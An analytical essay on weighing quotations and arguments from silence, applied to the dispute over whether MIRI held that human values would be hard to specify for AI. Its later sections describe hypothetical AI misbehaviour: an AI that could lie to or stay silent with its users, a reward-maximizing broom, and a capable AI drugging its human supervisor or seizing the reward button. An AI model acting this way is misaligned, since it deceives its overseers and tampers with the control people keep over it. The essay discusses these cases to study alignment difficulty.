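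Many matches, however, are much weaker evidence when they come from copies of the same paragraph. Among 500 independent texts, ten or more accidental matches would turn up only about 3% of the time, so a critic who found ten would have a fairly good case. With the copies, one accident produces ten matches at once, and the probability of ten or more is again 39.5%. A critic should therefore trace each quotation to its earliest version before counting it. An author who keeps reusing a paragraph probably thinks it matters, but the repetition doesn't make an ambiguous paragraph clearer.

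Passages by colleagues who read each other's drafts are only partly independent. Soares and Yudkowsky may use the same phrase because both believe what it says, or because one picked it up from the other. Their two passages are therefore stronger evidence than one passage, but weaker than two written independently.

### When nobody can find the passage

Bensinger also makes an argument from silence, the inference that people did not hold a claim because no text states it. Some critics say that MIRI thought alignment would be hard largely because AI was bad at language, so good language models should have made MIRI more optimistic. Bensinger answered that if MIRI had ever believed this, it should be easy to find someone like Yudkowsky or Soares saying so in the last twenty years, and that if nobody can, the obvious explanation is that they didn't believe it.

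Historians often use arguments from silence but distrust them. *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus* (Duncan 2012) sets out conditions that John Lange collected from handbooks of historical method in 1966. A surviving document must fail to mention the event, its author must have meant to list every event of that kind, and the event must be one the author could not have overlooked. Few texts about AI risk meet the second condition. A research agenda comes closer than most, because its purpose is to set out the open problems.

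A weaker argument from silence can still provide some evidence, despite the slogan that absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence. The bibliography *The Argument from Silence* (2012) includes a paper in which the philosopher Elliott Sober tests the slogan with the Law of Likelihood. Under this law, an observation favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable, and the likelihood ratio measures how strongly. Silence is an observation too, so its strength as evidence depends on how probable it would have been if the authors had held the belief.

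Suppose there are 100 relevant texts, and each has probability q of stating a belief that its author held. If the authors all held the belief, the probability that none of the texts states it is (1 − q)^100. The last column of the table assumes a 50% prior probability that the authors held the belief, and that no text appears to state a belief its author didn't hold.

| q | Chance that all 100 texts omit a belief the authors held | Probability, given silence, that they did not hold it |
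|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| 2% | 13% | 88% |
| 1% | 37% | 73% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 62% |

The inference is very strong if people would mention the belief in one text out of twenty, but weak if they would mention it in one out of two hundred. Assumptions that seem too obvious to state belong near the bottom of the table.

Even basic assumptions can go unstated. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers about aligning AI with human values and found that most of them never define values. They had expected definitions so confidently that the first draft of their list of questions didn't ask whether a paper had one. A paper that doesn't define values can still rely on an idea of what they are, and its methods can show what that idea is. Smart and colleagues conclude that the field mostly treats people's preferences as a substitute for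 their values, and they base this largely on the methods, which train systems on data about what people prefer.

### Silences that are not independent

Multiplying the same factor a hundred times also assumes that each silence is independent of the others. *The Argument from Silence, Part 2* (2012), an essay on whether early Christian writers knew the story of Jesus's empty tomb, treats each writer's silence as a separate piece of evidence. The chain rule of probability combines them. If H is the claim that the writers held the belief and S₁, S₂ and S₃ are their silences, then

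P(S₁ & S₂ & S₃ | H) = P(S₁ | H) × P(S₂ | S₁ & H) × P(S₃ | S₁ & S₂ & H)

The later factors can be much closer to 1 than the earlier ones. If a researcher left an assumption out of one paper because everyone around him shared it, he would probably leave it out of the next paper too.

Suppose a reader thinks q is equally likely to be 5% or 0.5%. The chance that none of a hundred texts mentions the belief is 0.6% in the first case and 61% in the second, which averages to about 31%. Averaging q first, to 2.75%, and treating the texts as independent at that rate gives only about 6%, a fifth of the correct figure. This method is wrong because it ignores that finding no mention in the first fifty texts makes it more likely that people rarely write the belief down, and so more likely that the next fifty won't mention it either.

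Duncan uses a Sherlock Holmes story to illustrate another weakness in Bensinger's argument. Holmes infers that a racehorse's thief was someone the stable dog knew, because the dog did not bark. But he only infers that the dog was quiet, because nobody mentions a bark. Bensinger likewise has no complete reading of MIRI's texts to show that the passage is missing. He infers that it is missing because nobody has produced it.

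Milstead's *Religion and Arguments from Silence* shows how quickly extra steps weaken an argument from silence. It uses a model by the philosopher Timothy McGrew, which asks whether a writer would have noticed the fact, whether he would have recorded it, and whether the record would have survived and reached modern historians. If each has a probability of 0.9, silence raises the probability that the fact is false from 50% to 79%. If each has a probability of 0.67, silence raises it to less than 60%.

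Milstead then applies the model to the Victorian critic Walter Cassels, who argued that the second-century bishop Papias did not know the Gospels of Luke and John. Papias's own work is lost, so Cassels relied on the later historian Eusebius, who doesn't report that Papias mentioned them. The argument now has six steps, three for Papias and three for Eusebius. If each step has a probability of 0.95, the silence raises the probability of Cassels's conclusion from 50% to 79%. If each has a probability of 0.6, the conclusion stays close to 50%.

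People generally know their own main reasons for a view, so it is easy to accept that someone at MIRI would have noticed. A record is less certain to have survived, because colleagues also talk in offices and private messages. But MIRI published a great deal, and its critics have good reason to look for embarrassing sentences, so surviving evidence would probably have been found. Duncan cites Christopher Stephens for the point that missing evidence counts when someone has actively looked for it, as people have here.

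### Bensinger's argument and Barnett's answer

Everything then depends on q, which differs between the belief that Bensinger denies and the one that Barnett suspects.

Bensinger denies that MIRI saw AI's weakness at language as a big part of why alignment is hard. MIRI's writers spent years explaining the difficulty, and people who do that normally give their main reasons. Even if only one relevant text in twenty would have stated this reason, its absence from a hundred such texts would be strong evidence that it wasn't a main one. Bensinger can also cite MIRI's 2014 research agenda, which says that the problem is something else. Barnett doesn't dispute the conclusion, and agrees that MIRI people never thought the problem was merely getting AI to understand human values.

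Barnett guesses in a footnote that MIRI people expected machines to understand natural language only just before they reached general intelligence, too late to use that understanding for alignment. That would explain why specifying good objectives looked harder to them than it has turned out to be. People seldom explain why they aren't planning to use a tool they don't expect to have, so q could easily be below 1%. Finding no text that states this expectation would then be only weak evidence against his guess.

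But a low q doesn't support the guess. With q at 0.5%, a hundred silent texts should still lower the guess's probability from 50% to 38%, or from 10% to 6%. If critics could establish a hidden assumption just by calling it too obvious to write down, they could attribute almost anything to anyone. Barnett's positive evidence is the 2010 comment and Bensinger's concession about GPT-3 and GPT-4. The comment is weak evidence for the reasons above. The concession is better, but Bensinger admitted only a failure to predict.

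Traces in MIRI's work, of the kind that Smart and colleagues look for in methods, would be better evidence. Barnett's guess would gain support if MIRI's authors, when proposing ways to specify human values, never considered asking a machine in plain English, or dismissed the idea because no machine would understand in time. It would lose support if they rejected the idea for a different reason.

Duncan doubts that anyone can put a number on "would have mentioned" and thinks that only an expert who knows similar evidence can judge it. He may be right about Paul's letters, but there are enough MIRI texts for a rough estimate. A researcher could take several beliefs that the authors confirm they held before 2022 and count how many of the relevant texts state each one. The estimate would probably be too high, because people more readily remember and confirm beliefs they wrote down. It would still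 be better than each side assuming whatever value of q suits it.

### Measuring how prominent a text was

So far each text has counted equally, but a sentence from a main statement of an argument should count for more than one from a forum thread. There are several ways to measure a text's prominence, all imperfect.

Academics usually count citations. Smart and colleagues began with four papers, chosen partly because each had more than 1,000 citations on Google Scholar. They gathered 576 papers that cite those four and sorted them by citation count, which they call a "weak proxy" for quality and impact. Citations are an even weaker proxy for MIRI's writings, because many of these are blog posts and talks that academics have little reason to cite.

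Points and comments on a forum show how much readers liked a post or wanted to argue about it, so they can badly mislead someone looking for the texts that best state an argument. On LessWrong, Bensinger's "When is a mind me?", a post about personal identity, has 144 points and 130 comments. His "An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin" has 91 points and 26 comments, but anyone reconstructing his case for AI risk should read it first.

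Later disputes can also make an old text famous. Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* received at least three comments in October 2024 that link to Barnett's post. Counting links today would therefore mix the essay's importance to the old argument with the attention it got from later disputes about that argument. The measure should include only citations and links from before the cut-off date, which is the date by which a text must exist to count as anticipating the evidence.

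A reading list from that period avoids this problem and shows what people thought newcomers should know. But its compilers may have preferred a vivid parable to a more exact paper, so the list is better evidence of what readers absorbed than of what the author's reasoning required.

The best guide to which claims an author considers central is usually the author's own summary. Yudkowsky once reduced his case to five theses, one of which was that human value is complex. He wrote that together they seemed to imply that making an AI friendly involves a large extra difficulty. An author limited to five claims has to decide which ones matter. But he may have written the summary for one audience or changed his mind a year later, so two summaries from different years are much better than one.

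The likelihood ratio can account for whether a match comes from a book chapter or a comment in a thread. Suppose that a chapter on why alignment is hard would state a premise half the time if it were central to the argument, and would accidentally seem to state it 2% of the time if it weren't. A match in the chapter then has a ratio of 25, and the absence of a match is evidence against the premise being central by a factor of about 2. A comment might state the premise 1% of the time if it were central and seem to state it 0.5% of the time if it weren't. A match there has a ratio of 2, and the absence of one is practically no evidence. The figures differ because a chapter's author has to decide what a reader needs to follow the case, while someone writing a comment is answering one person about one point.

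Comments can still be good evidence of what a writer believed. He may be franker with a colleague in a thread than in a book for the general public, and a clear comment can show that he held a view at the time. But to show that his argument depended on that view, a critic needs a text in which the writer sets out the argument.

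## Selective quotation and lost context

A quotation can come from the right author, and even from one of his main texts, and still mislead because of what it leaves out. A selective quotation is an accurate excerpt used to support a claim that its context does not support. All quotations leave something out, but a selective one leaves out text that would have changed the reader's conclusion. The excerpt alone has a likelihood ratio well above 1 for the claim, but the excerpt together with its surroundings has a ratio of about 1 or less. The definition doesn't require intent to mislead, since someone who copies a striking line from another person's post may never have seen the sentences around it.

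### Four ways to lose the context

One way to misrepresent a text is to quote a sentence without the argument it belongs to. MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* is an edited transcript of a talk that Soares gave at Google in 2017. In it, he said that an AI system's actions "will only ever follow from the execution of the instructions that we initiate". Quoted alone, this sounds like reassurance that machines do as they are told. But Soares was explaining why nobody should expect AI to rebel against its own code, and he went on to say that the serious question is whether people have specified the right objectives.

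Selective quotation can also turn an example or a supposition into a thesis. The Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change for the British government, used a model that assumed a 0.1% annual chance of human extinction, because discussing how much weight to give future generations required some such number. In 2016 the Global Priorities Project wrote that the review had "suggested" this figure, which is nearly accurate, but then called it an "estimate" in a full-page pull-quote. The *Atlantic* built an article on the resulting comparison, in which people were more likely to die in an extinction event than in a car crash. After a critic on Tumblr traced the number to its source, the Global Priorities Project published a correction and the magazine changed its article. Everyone had copied the 0.1% figure accurately until the magazine's correction notice, which gave a figure ten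 times too high.

A quoter can also treat someone's endorsement of a sentence as if that person had written it. A person who writes "well said" under a comment may agree with all of it, like the phrasing, or just be encouraging an ally. He didn't choose the words, so it is risky to infer his views from their exact meaning.

Finally, a quoter can merge passages written at different times. In *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), a mathematics student wrote on LessWrong that donating to SIAI, as MIRI then called itself, probably did more harm than good. Anyone who reports this today as a view about MIRI is applying an old opinion to an organisation that has since changed, as the student acknowledged in a later note. Merging does more damage when someone combines a premise from a 2008 essay with a conclusion from a 2022 one, because the supposed author may never have made the resulting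 argument.

### The 2010 comment in its thread

The line that Yudkowsky endorsed in 2010 comes from the comments under that student's post. The post is about whether Yudkowsky's claims about his own importance were putting intelligent people off the subject, but some commenters had moved on to whether predictions about AI deserve any credence. One of them could imagine a machine someday understanding an English sentence, but found a superintelligence controlling Earth's destiny too much to believe.

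A second commenter replied that taking charge of the planet's future is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and thought the gap as small as the one between Einstein's intelligence and George W. Bush's. The commenter added that sixty years earlier, a sceptic might have accepted that a computer could one day play a legal game of chess, but not that it could beat several grandmasters at once. That step took only a few decades, and the commenter doubted that going from understanding English to controlling the Earth would take as long. Yudkowsky replied "Well said" to this whole comment.

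The commenters were discussing how far apart two abilities are and how long it takes to get from one to the other, not how to give an AI good goals. They also disagreed about what the line meant. One objected that people could once have said the same about playing good chess, and would have been wrong. Another answered that understanding requires a much deeper model than playing does, and a third thought the word "understanding" already presumed general intelligence. If Yudkowsky also read the word that way, the line is about machines with a full human grasp of language, and it is debatable whether GPT-4 was one.

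In 2023 someone claimed that Yudkowsky had "very clearly" thought a major part of the problem was that AI would not understand human concepts and preferences until very slightly before superintelligence, or after it. Another participant asked for a text that showed this. Barnett quoted one line of a comment and Yudkowsky's reply, but left out the rest of the comment. This led Barnett and Bensinger to argue over whether the line gave the claim "some support" or was merely consistent with it.

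Part of the reason they could not agree is that the claim has two halves. Let T be the statement that Yudkowsky expected machines to understand human concepts only at about the time of superintelligence, and let M be the statement that he saw this as a major part of the alignment problem. Then

P(T & M) = P(T) × P(M | T)

Suppose a reader gives T a probability of 60%, and M a probability of 20% if T is true. The full claim then has a probability of 12%. If the 2010 comment raises T to 80% and doesn't change the probability of M given T, the full claim rises to 16%. Barnett was therefore entitled to say "some support". But all of that support comes from the increase in T, and Bensinger was asking about M. He was quite willing to call T a failed prediction, but he asked how expecting slow progress in language could show that Yudkowsky thought solving language was a major part of alignment.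 Barnett replied, correctly, that Bensinger had reworded the claim. The original wording still includes M, though, and the comment doesn't support that part.

Barnett did offer a way to connect the two halves. If Yudkowsky expected machines to master language very late, that might explain why he illustrated alignment with a genie who, asked to get your mother away from a burning building, throws her out of it. This is a reasonable guess, but confirming it would require a text in which Yudkowsky himself connects the genie with when machines would understand English.

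Another commenter then posted the missing sentences. This commenter read Yudkowsky as agreeing that superintelligence would come soon after language understanding, and thought the prediction could still come true because a few decades have not yet passed. The restored sentences also weaken the case for T. An interval shorter than "a few decades" could be fifteen years, which would leave plenty of time to use a machine's command of English in alignment work, whereas "very slightly before" would leave almost none.

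The quotation still shows that in 2010 Yudkowsky liked a sentence that puts understanding English close to superintelligence in difficulty. He was probably agreeing with more than the phrasing, because the second commenter had mentioned that Yudkowsky made a similar point himself. Someone who thinks this way is unlikely to expect many years in which machines are fluent in English but much worse than people at science. That fits Bensinger's later concession that he and Yudkowsky had not foreseen GPT-3 and GPT-4 so early. A critic can use the comment to argue that Yudkowsky misjudged the order in which abilities would arrive, but not to show what he thought made alignment hard.

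Barnett also complained about lost context, saying that Bensinger, Yudkowsky and Soares had all taken his post, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, to mean that MIRI thought AI would not understand human values. He had rejected this reading more than once in the post, which now opens with a request that readers not interpret it that way.

### The broom in "Fantasia"

Barnett took more care with a passage from Soares's 2017 talk. Soares showed the scene in Disney's "Fantasia" in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the workshop. Barnett quotes Soares's remark that "as fictional depictions of AI go, this is pretty realistic" as evidence that MIRI worried about objectives that fail to capture what people intend. In a footnote, Barnett says he doesn't think he is taking Soares out of context, and he gives a longer excerpt so that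 readers can judge.

In the talk, Soares imagines that Mickey writes a program for the broom, with this scoring function:

U = 1 if the cauldron is full, 0 if it is empty

The broom searches for actions that make its expected score high. Soares asks why it would go to extreme lengths, and answers that the "first difficulty" is that the function omits other things Mickey cares about. Barnett's longer excerpt ends there and supports his use of the remark, because Soares plainly thought the scene illustrates a badly specified objective.

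The second difficulty in the talk is that Mickey told the broom to maximize its expected score. A broom that is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full can still become surer, for instance by adding water in case of a leak. If another pail would raise the probability to 99.91%, the expected score would go up by 0.0001. The function has no penalty for a wet floor, so the broom fetches the pail.

The flood depends on both difficulties. Soares writes out a fuller function that subtracts 10 points if the workshop floods. With that term, the broom would leave the pail alone if using it raised the probability of a flood by more than one in 100,000. A broom that needed only 99.9% would stop even with the original function. On the second difficulty, Soares says that maximising makes small errors in the function "blow up".

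None of this refutes the point Barnett used the quotation to make. It matters more for his later prediction that near-future AI systems won't fail dramatically at filling a cauldron. If a chatbot knows without being told that people dislike flooded rooms, that is evidence about the first difficulty. It is much weaker evidence about the second, which concerns what a system does when it pushes a score as high as it can.

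Barnett's quotations from the talk also omit a footnote, leaving only its number, a stray "5", at the end of one sentence. In that footnote, which appears in MIRI's transcript, Soares answers people who think vague English instructions will be enough because advanced AI will understand English. He replies that a system can learn a great deal about human language and concepts as part of its model of the world without any of it changing the system's objective. This is his most direct statement in the talk about language and goals, so anyone arguing about what he thought in 2017 should read it. It only partly supports his defenders, because he adds that someone still has to define a process by which the objective improves, and that this is tricky. How much that matters to the dispute over value specification also depends on MIRI's other texts.

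A fair quotation also keeps the words "as fictional depictions of AI go". Soares had just made fun of journalists who illustrate AI articles with pictures of the Terminator, and he was offering a better picture. Shortening his remark to "pretty realistic" turns a comparison between films into a forecast. Soares made the same comparison in an interview with Nautilus, where he said that the broom doesn't rebel but does its task "all too well". He had evidently thought about the example and meant it, but this is less clear for Yudkowsky's two words under somebody else's comment.

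### How often scholars misreport their sources

Medical researchers have studied inaccurate quotation more than anyone else. They distinguish citation errors, such as a wrong page number, from quotation errors, in which the source does not support the claim attributed to it. They count paraphrase as quotation, so their figures cover plain mistakes as well as selective quotation. In a major error, the source doesn't support the claim at all. In one example, authors stated that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mention the condition. A minor error is something like writing "42 patients" when the source reported 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

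*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) pooled studies in which researchers had picked references from journal articles, usually at random, and checked them against the sources. Jergas and Baethge updated it in 2025 with *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*.

| | Studies | Sample | All errors (95% confidence interval) | Major errors (95% confidence interval) |
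|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jergas and Baethge, 2015 | 28 | 7,321 references | 25.4% (19.5–32.4) | 11.9% (8.4–16.6) |
| Baethge and Jergas, 2025 | 46 | 32,074 quotations | 16.9% (14.1–20.0) | 8.0% (6.4–10.0) |

The two reviews differ mainly because the counting changed, not because medical authors became more careful. In 2015 the two authors counted mostly by reference. In 2025 they counted by quotation, and estimated the number of quotations where a study hadn't reported it. A medical article uses each of its references about 1.56 times on average, so 25 errors among 100 references are 25 errors among 156 quotations, or 16%. When the two authors recalculated the original 28 studies in the new way, they got 17.0%. They found no trend in the error rate over about forty years. Mogull's *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* (2017), which also counts by quotation, puts the rate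 in original research articles at 14.5%.

About one quotation in six is wrong in some way, and about one in twelve is seriously wrong, in articles that mostly went through peer review. Baethge and Jergas cite an earlier count in which only 5% of the wrong quotations were of negligible importance to the article's message.

Nobody knows the error rate for forum posts, blog essays and comment threads about AI risk. Both reviews exclude quotations on the web, and the medical figures vary too much within medicine to be a good guide to anything else. Baethge and Jergas calculate that the rate in a further study of the same kind could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 46%. Informal writers can link straight to a passage, and the person they quote may object within hours, which should reduce errors. But they often write from memory and cite nothing, and many are trying to win an argument.

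Measuring the rate would be hard too. It would require a random sample of quotations, and the best-known ones are famous because people fought over them. Jergas and Baethge faced a similar problem with three studies of how other authors had cited one particular paper. They left these out of their main analysis, since researchers may choose such a paper because people often cite it wrongly. About 60% of the references had problems in one of the three studies, and 12% did in another. The people checking the sample would also have to agree on what counts as an error. Raters of medical citations usually agree fairly well, but in the one study that measured minor errors separately, they agreed on those only slightly more often than chance. Raters of a Yudkowsky quotation would have to agree on what he meant, which is often what is in dispute.

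The medical figures are still a reason to avoid hasty accusations. If 8% of quotations in these debates were seriously wrong, and the errors were independent, an essay that relied on ten quotations would have a 57% chance of containing at least one serious error. A single bad quotation in an opponent's essay is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty, and the other nine quotations still need a response.

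### Checking an excerpt

Baethge and Jergas advise readers to spot-check quotations. It makes sense to begin with whichever ones the argument could not do without.

1. Find the original and read from where the author takes up the subject to where he leaves it. Look hard at the edges of the excerpt and at any ellipsis or footnote number inside it. If it ends at a "first difficulty", look for the second.
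2. Write down the question the author was answering. If the quoter is asking a different one, some further premise has to connect them, and the quoter should state it and give evidence for it.
3. Establish who wrote the words. If the author was only agreeing with someone, look for a place where he makes the point himself. The commenter who wrote the 2010 line said that Yudkowsky had made a similar point, and that passage would be better to quote.
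4. Decide whether the author was asserting the sentence, supposing it for the sake of a calculation, or telling a story. If it was a story, find where he says what it illustrates.
5. Put a date on every passage, and check whether the author has changed the page since. If two passages come from different years, see whether either one supports the claim without the other.
6. Replace the excerpt with a fair one-sentence summary of the whole passage and see whether the quoter's argument still works. Then try the same summary in an argument for the opposite claim. If it fits there equally well, the passage supports neither side.

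## The dispute over whether MIRI said human values would be hard to specify

Most of the quotations examined so far come from one dispute, about what MIRI people used to think about human values. In October 2023, Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 had made part of the alignment problem look easier than they had said it would be. They replied that he had misunderstood them. Both sides could quote real passages, because "values are hard" can mean four different things:

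1. Understanding: advanced AI will not understand human values.
2. Specification: it is hard to obtain an explicit function that ranks outcomes as humans would.
3. Pursuit: it is hard to make an AI pursue such a function, even for someone who already has one.
4. Timing: machines will become good at language only shortly before they surpass humans in general.

A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others. GPT-4's fluency is evidence against the timing claim, and against the understanding claim if anybody made it. It bears much less on the pursuit claim, because a system can accurately model what people want without pursuing it. The two sides disagree most about specification.

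### The Outcome Pump

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines that your elderly mother is in a burning building and that you, in a wheelchair, can't reach her. You have an Outcome Pump, a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. You set the probability of a reset for each outcome. If heads triggers a reset 99% of the time and tails 1% of the time, a fair coin's odds go from 1:1 to 99:1 in favour of tails, because tails avoids a reset 99 times as often as heads.

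You can't give the Pump instructions in English, so you hold up a photograph to identify your mother and set the Pump so that a reset becomes less likely the farther she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. The Pump also has a Regret Button and avoids futures in which you press it, but a burning beam crushes you before you can. If you had ruled out explosions, she might have fallen from a window and broken her neck.

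You could keep adding conditions to the wish. Yudkowsky points out that you also care whether she is burned or traumatised, whether the family dog dies, and whether somebody else dies saving her. The wish would grow into a table recording your judgement of every possible future. The shortest program that would reproduce all those judgements has a finite length, called their Kolmogorov complexity, but he stresses that this length need not be small. He concludes that no safe wish is smaller than "an entire human morality".

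The Pump has no mind, so it can't misunderstand anybody, and it carries out its function perfectly, so only the function can go wrong. Yudkowsky therefore asserts the specification claim here and leaves the other three open. In May 2024 he added a note denying that the essay was about what a superintelligence could understand, and he was right about the story. But the story supports Barnett just as well, since Barnett says that people at MIRI thought human values would be hard to specify, not hard to understand.

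### The record up to 2017

In a 2004 paper about what a friendly AI should want, Yudkowsky had already written that saying what we want was the easiest part of the problem to explain, and that it wasn't the hardest part. Defenders can cite this as early evidence that he put the main difficulty elsewhere. But he was comparing explaining why you want to fly to London with explaining a Boeing 747. Explaining a goal to a reader is easier than writing it as a function, and he doesn't say that writing the function would be easy.

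"Magical Categories" (2008) is harder to classify. In it, Yudkowsky criticised a plan to give an AI good values by training it on examples such as smiling faces, because the AI might end up valuing tiny pictures of smiles. In a review posted with *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, one reader takes the essay to be about categories that matter for what machines can do as well as for what they want, and complains that others take it to be only about the latter.

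These essays assume a future AI whose goals take the form of a utility function over states of the world. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a MIRI paper from 2012, states this assumption explicitly. Somebody has to supply the utility function, and the AI will ignore whatever the function leaves out.

Bensinger relied on the same picture in "The genie knows, but doesn't care" (2013), where he denied the understanding claim outright. He argued that a superintelligent genie should understand your wish better than you do. But its goals come from a "seed", the simpler, self-improving program that people write first, and the programmers have to get the seed's goals right before any superintelligence exists to help them. Bensinger treats specifying the goals and making the AI pursue them as one job. He says anyone who found the code that makes an AI care about its programmers' true intentions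 would have solved the theory of friendly AI. Barnett reads the essay in a similar way, with the genie too faithfully pursuing the function you gave it instead of what you meant.

Bostrom, who was not at MIRI, made a similar point in *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI whose goal is to make people happy might put electrodes in their brains, even though it knew its programmers did not intend this. He also wrote that year that the difficulty is finding a value that would be safe for a superintelligence to pursue and that people could install in a seed AI.

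MIRI's documents from these years contain the plainest statements about specification. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Value identification problem*, a page on the Arbital website, defines the problem as pinpointing valuable outcomes to an advanced agent and distinguishing them from others. He names the complexity of human values as a central difficulty. According to Arbital's page on that complexity, a nice AI might not be especially hard to build if the right goal were very simple to encode, but "niceness requires a lot of work to specify". Soares wrote in his 2016 paper on value learning that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". He assumed that the machine already had the model, so the difficulty lay in getting the preferences out of it.

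The 2017 version of MIRI's technical agenda dealt with three of the four claims within a few paragraphs. It argued that an AI smart enough to work out its operators' goals wouldn't necessarily pursue them, so it must also be built to do so. Humans, for example, understand what natural selection "intended" sex for, but use contraception anyway. The agenda also said that writing out the operators' full intentions for a machine would be "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks".

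The table covers the passages that the two sides cite. "No" means that the author denied the claim, and "open" means that the passage doesn't settle it.

| Author and text | Understanding | Specification | Pursuit | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" (2007) | Open | Yes | Open | Open |
| Yudkowsky, "Magical Categories" (2008) | Readers disagree | Yes | Readers disagree | Open |
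| Bensinger, "The genie knows, but doesn't care" (2013) | No | Yes | Yes, as the same job | Partly |
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* (2014) | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Yudkowsky, Arbital definition (2015) | Open | Yes | Open | Open |
| Yudkowsky, fable in a talk (2016) | Open | Yes | Open | Open |
| Soares, paper on value learning (2016) | No, by implication | Yes | Open | Open |
| Soares, talk at Google (2017) | No | Yes | Yes | Open |
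| MIRI, technical agenda (2017 version) | No | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Yudkowsky, Arbital page on "fully updated deference" (2017) | Open | Yes | Open | Open |

The yeses in the column don't distinguish writing the function by hand from building a system that learns it. The 2017 agenda compares human intentions with cats. Nobody could plausibly write a rule that picks out cats in images, but a system can learn to do it from examples, and MIRI thought a system might learn values in a similar way. GPT-4 learned about values from human text, so its success fits the agenda's advice and doesn't refute the claim that writing the function by hand is hopeless.

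MIRI also said that learning values would be hard. The early *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* called a solution "vital" and described the work so far as attempts to start making progress. Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that every formal proposal for a function that would infer human values from evidence had been "immediately shot down". GPT-4 is relevant to these statements, and Barnett's argument depends on them.

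### Barnett's argument

Barnett's 2023 post is long and hedged, but its main argument has five steps:

1. MIRI people described value identification as a hard problem, and gave the complexity of human values as the main reason.
2. Solving it means having a function that people can consult openly and that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person. An AI that merely understands values isn't enough, because it might lie or stay silent.
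3. GPT-4 gives reasonable answers to ethical questions, tells good outcomes from bad ones where everyone can see the answer, and generally does what its user meant.
4. GPT-4 is therefore probably on the way to an adequate solution, and people could soon use a successor that also handles images as the function itself.
5. So value identification is easier than MIRI people made it sound, and they should probably become more optimistic about alignment.

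Barnett says repeatedly that he isn't attributing the understanding claim to MIRI. He agrees that people at MIRI have generally expected extra difficulty in getting an AI to care about human values, and he doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about maximising them or that value identification is completely solved. He offered to bet that, within the next few years, AI systems would distinguish valuable outcomes about as reliably as humans do.

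He also concludes that MIRI people used to think specification and pursuit were both hard, and that the idea that they only ever worried about pursuit "appears false". This conclusion is purely historical and depends only on the first step. Its truth doesn't depend on GPT-4, so a reply about what GPT-4 lacks can't refute it.

One commenter objected that MIRI had never said it would be hard to build an AI with GPT-4's grasp of values and willingness to answer honestly. Barnett replied that MIRI didn't need to have made that exact claim, because it had said that value specification would be hard, and such an AI largely provides it. His reply is sound if his definition of value specification matches MIRI's. He asked the commenter whether the definitions differed, whether they matched but the problem was still far from solved, or whether they matched and the problem was nearly solved but that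 wasn't enough. He was most sympathetic to the last answer. The question was a good one because each answer calls for different evidence.

### The replies from MIRI

Yudkowsky replied that getting something into an AI's preferences is different from getting it into its predictive model, and that MIRI was always talking about the preferences. He said progress on the predictive model helps about as much as smoother ball bearings would help someone build a perpetual motion machine. The machine would contain bearings, but they aren't what makes it hard to build.

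This would be a complete answer to someone who attributed the understanding claim to MIRI. But Barnett was talking about answers that people can read and use, which are more than knowledge hidden inside the AI and less than a motive that drives it. Another commenter doubted that the line between knowledge and motive is sharp in GPT-4, arguing that it is useful because, for it, predicting a good response is nearly the same as giving one. The commenter added that people, too, acquire morals partly by predicting how others will react.

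A commenter had said that MIRI really did believe nobody could direct a general AI to do simple everyday tasks safely, so GPT-4 should change MIRI's views a great deal. Bensinger, who had worked on the write-ups that used the bucket-filling broom from "Fantasia", replied that the example was a toy problem about a gap in theory. Filling a bucket sounds easy, yet nobody could write down a simple formal description of an optimiser that would do it without major side effects. MIRI hoped this would annoy somebody enough to work out the mathematics. Bensinger said MIRI would have been happy to use the example even if deep learning systems had already been filling buckets in 2016.

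On this account, specification meant a formal theory, which GPT-4 doesn't provide. The commenter replied that he had meant general AI, which he thought GPT-4 roughly was, and never robots or deep learning in general. He said MIRI had assumed that such a system would maximise a score. Bensinger accepted that messy methods count as much as elegant ones if they work, but he doubted that they would produce an AI that is powerful enough to matter and also accepts correction.

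Barnett also quotes two statements by Soares. In one, Soares recalls people arguing that an AI could of course learn what it needed to know about value by reading Wikipedia and watching some humans, and that the hard part was making it care. In the other, he says he has "long said" that most of the problem is pointing powerful cognition at anything at all, rather than working out what to point it at.

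Neither statement mentions a function that people could consult. The second also fits his 2017 talk imperfectly. In the talk, he said that the critical work was mostly in designing a process that learns values and in making sure that the maximising part of the system is correctly connected to the resulting function. He plainly made the pursuit claim there, five years before the chatbots, but he named two tasks and didn't say that one was much larger than the other.

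### Whether specifying values includes installing them

Barnett and Yudkowsky discussed this question in October 2024, in the comments under *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. Barnett asked why anyone would bring up the complexity of values unless it made alignment harder. He argued that if people have a working function, an AI needs to care only about the function's output, which is simple to point to, rather than about something as complicated as human values.

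Yudkowsky answered that even a perfect black box of this kind would at most simplify some approaches, because nobody knows how to point an AI at anything. He said it also wouldn't reduce the complexity of what has to end up inside the AI. He added that a function can't just be plugged in, because it must exist physically. If it takes the form of a person who presses a button when things go well, he argued, a capable AI that experiments will discover that it can also get the button pressed by drugging the person or building a robot to seize the button. Barnett replied that he was more optimistic about keeping the supervisor in control, partly because judging work tends to be easier than producing it.

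A third participant defended Yudkowsky's position with an analogy from biology. A scientist wants cells that will grow into meat in a vat, which takes about 500 genetic variants that wild cells lack. Someone then publishes a formula that identifies the right variants, so she can state her target briefly. But she still can't put the variants into a cell, and they won't all turn up by chance. The participant argued that complicated values likewise won't turn up by chance in an AI whose goals nobody can steer, however well people can describe those values.

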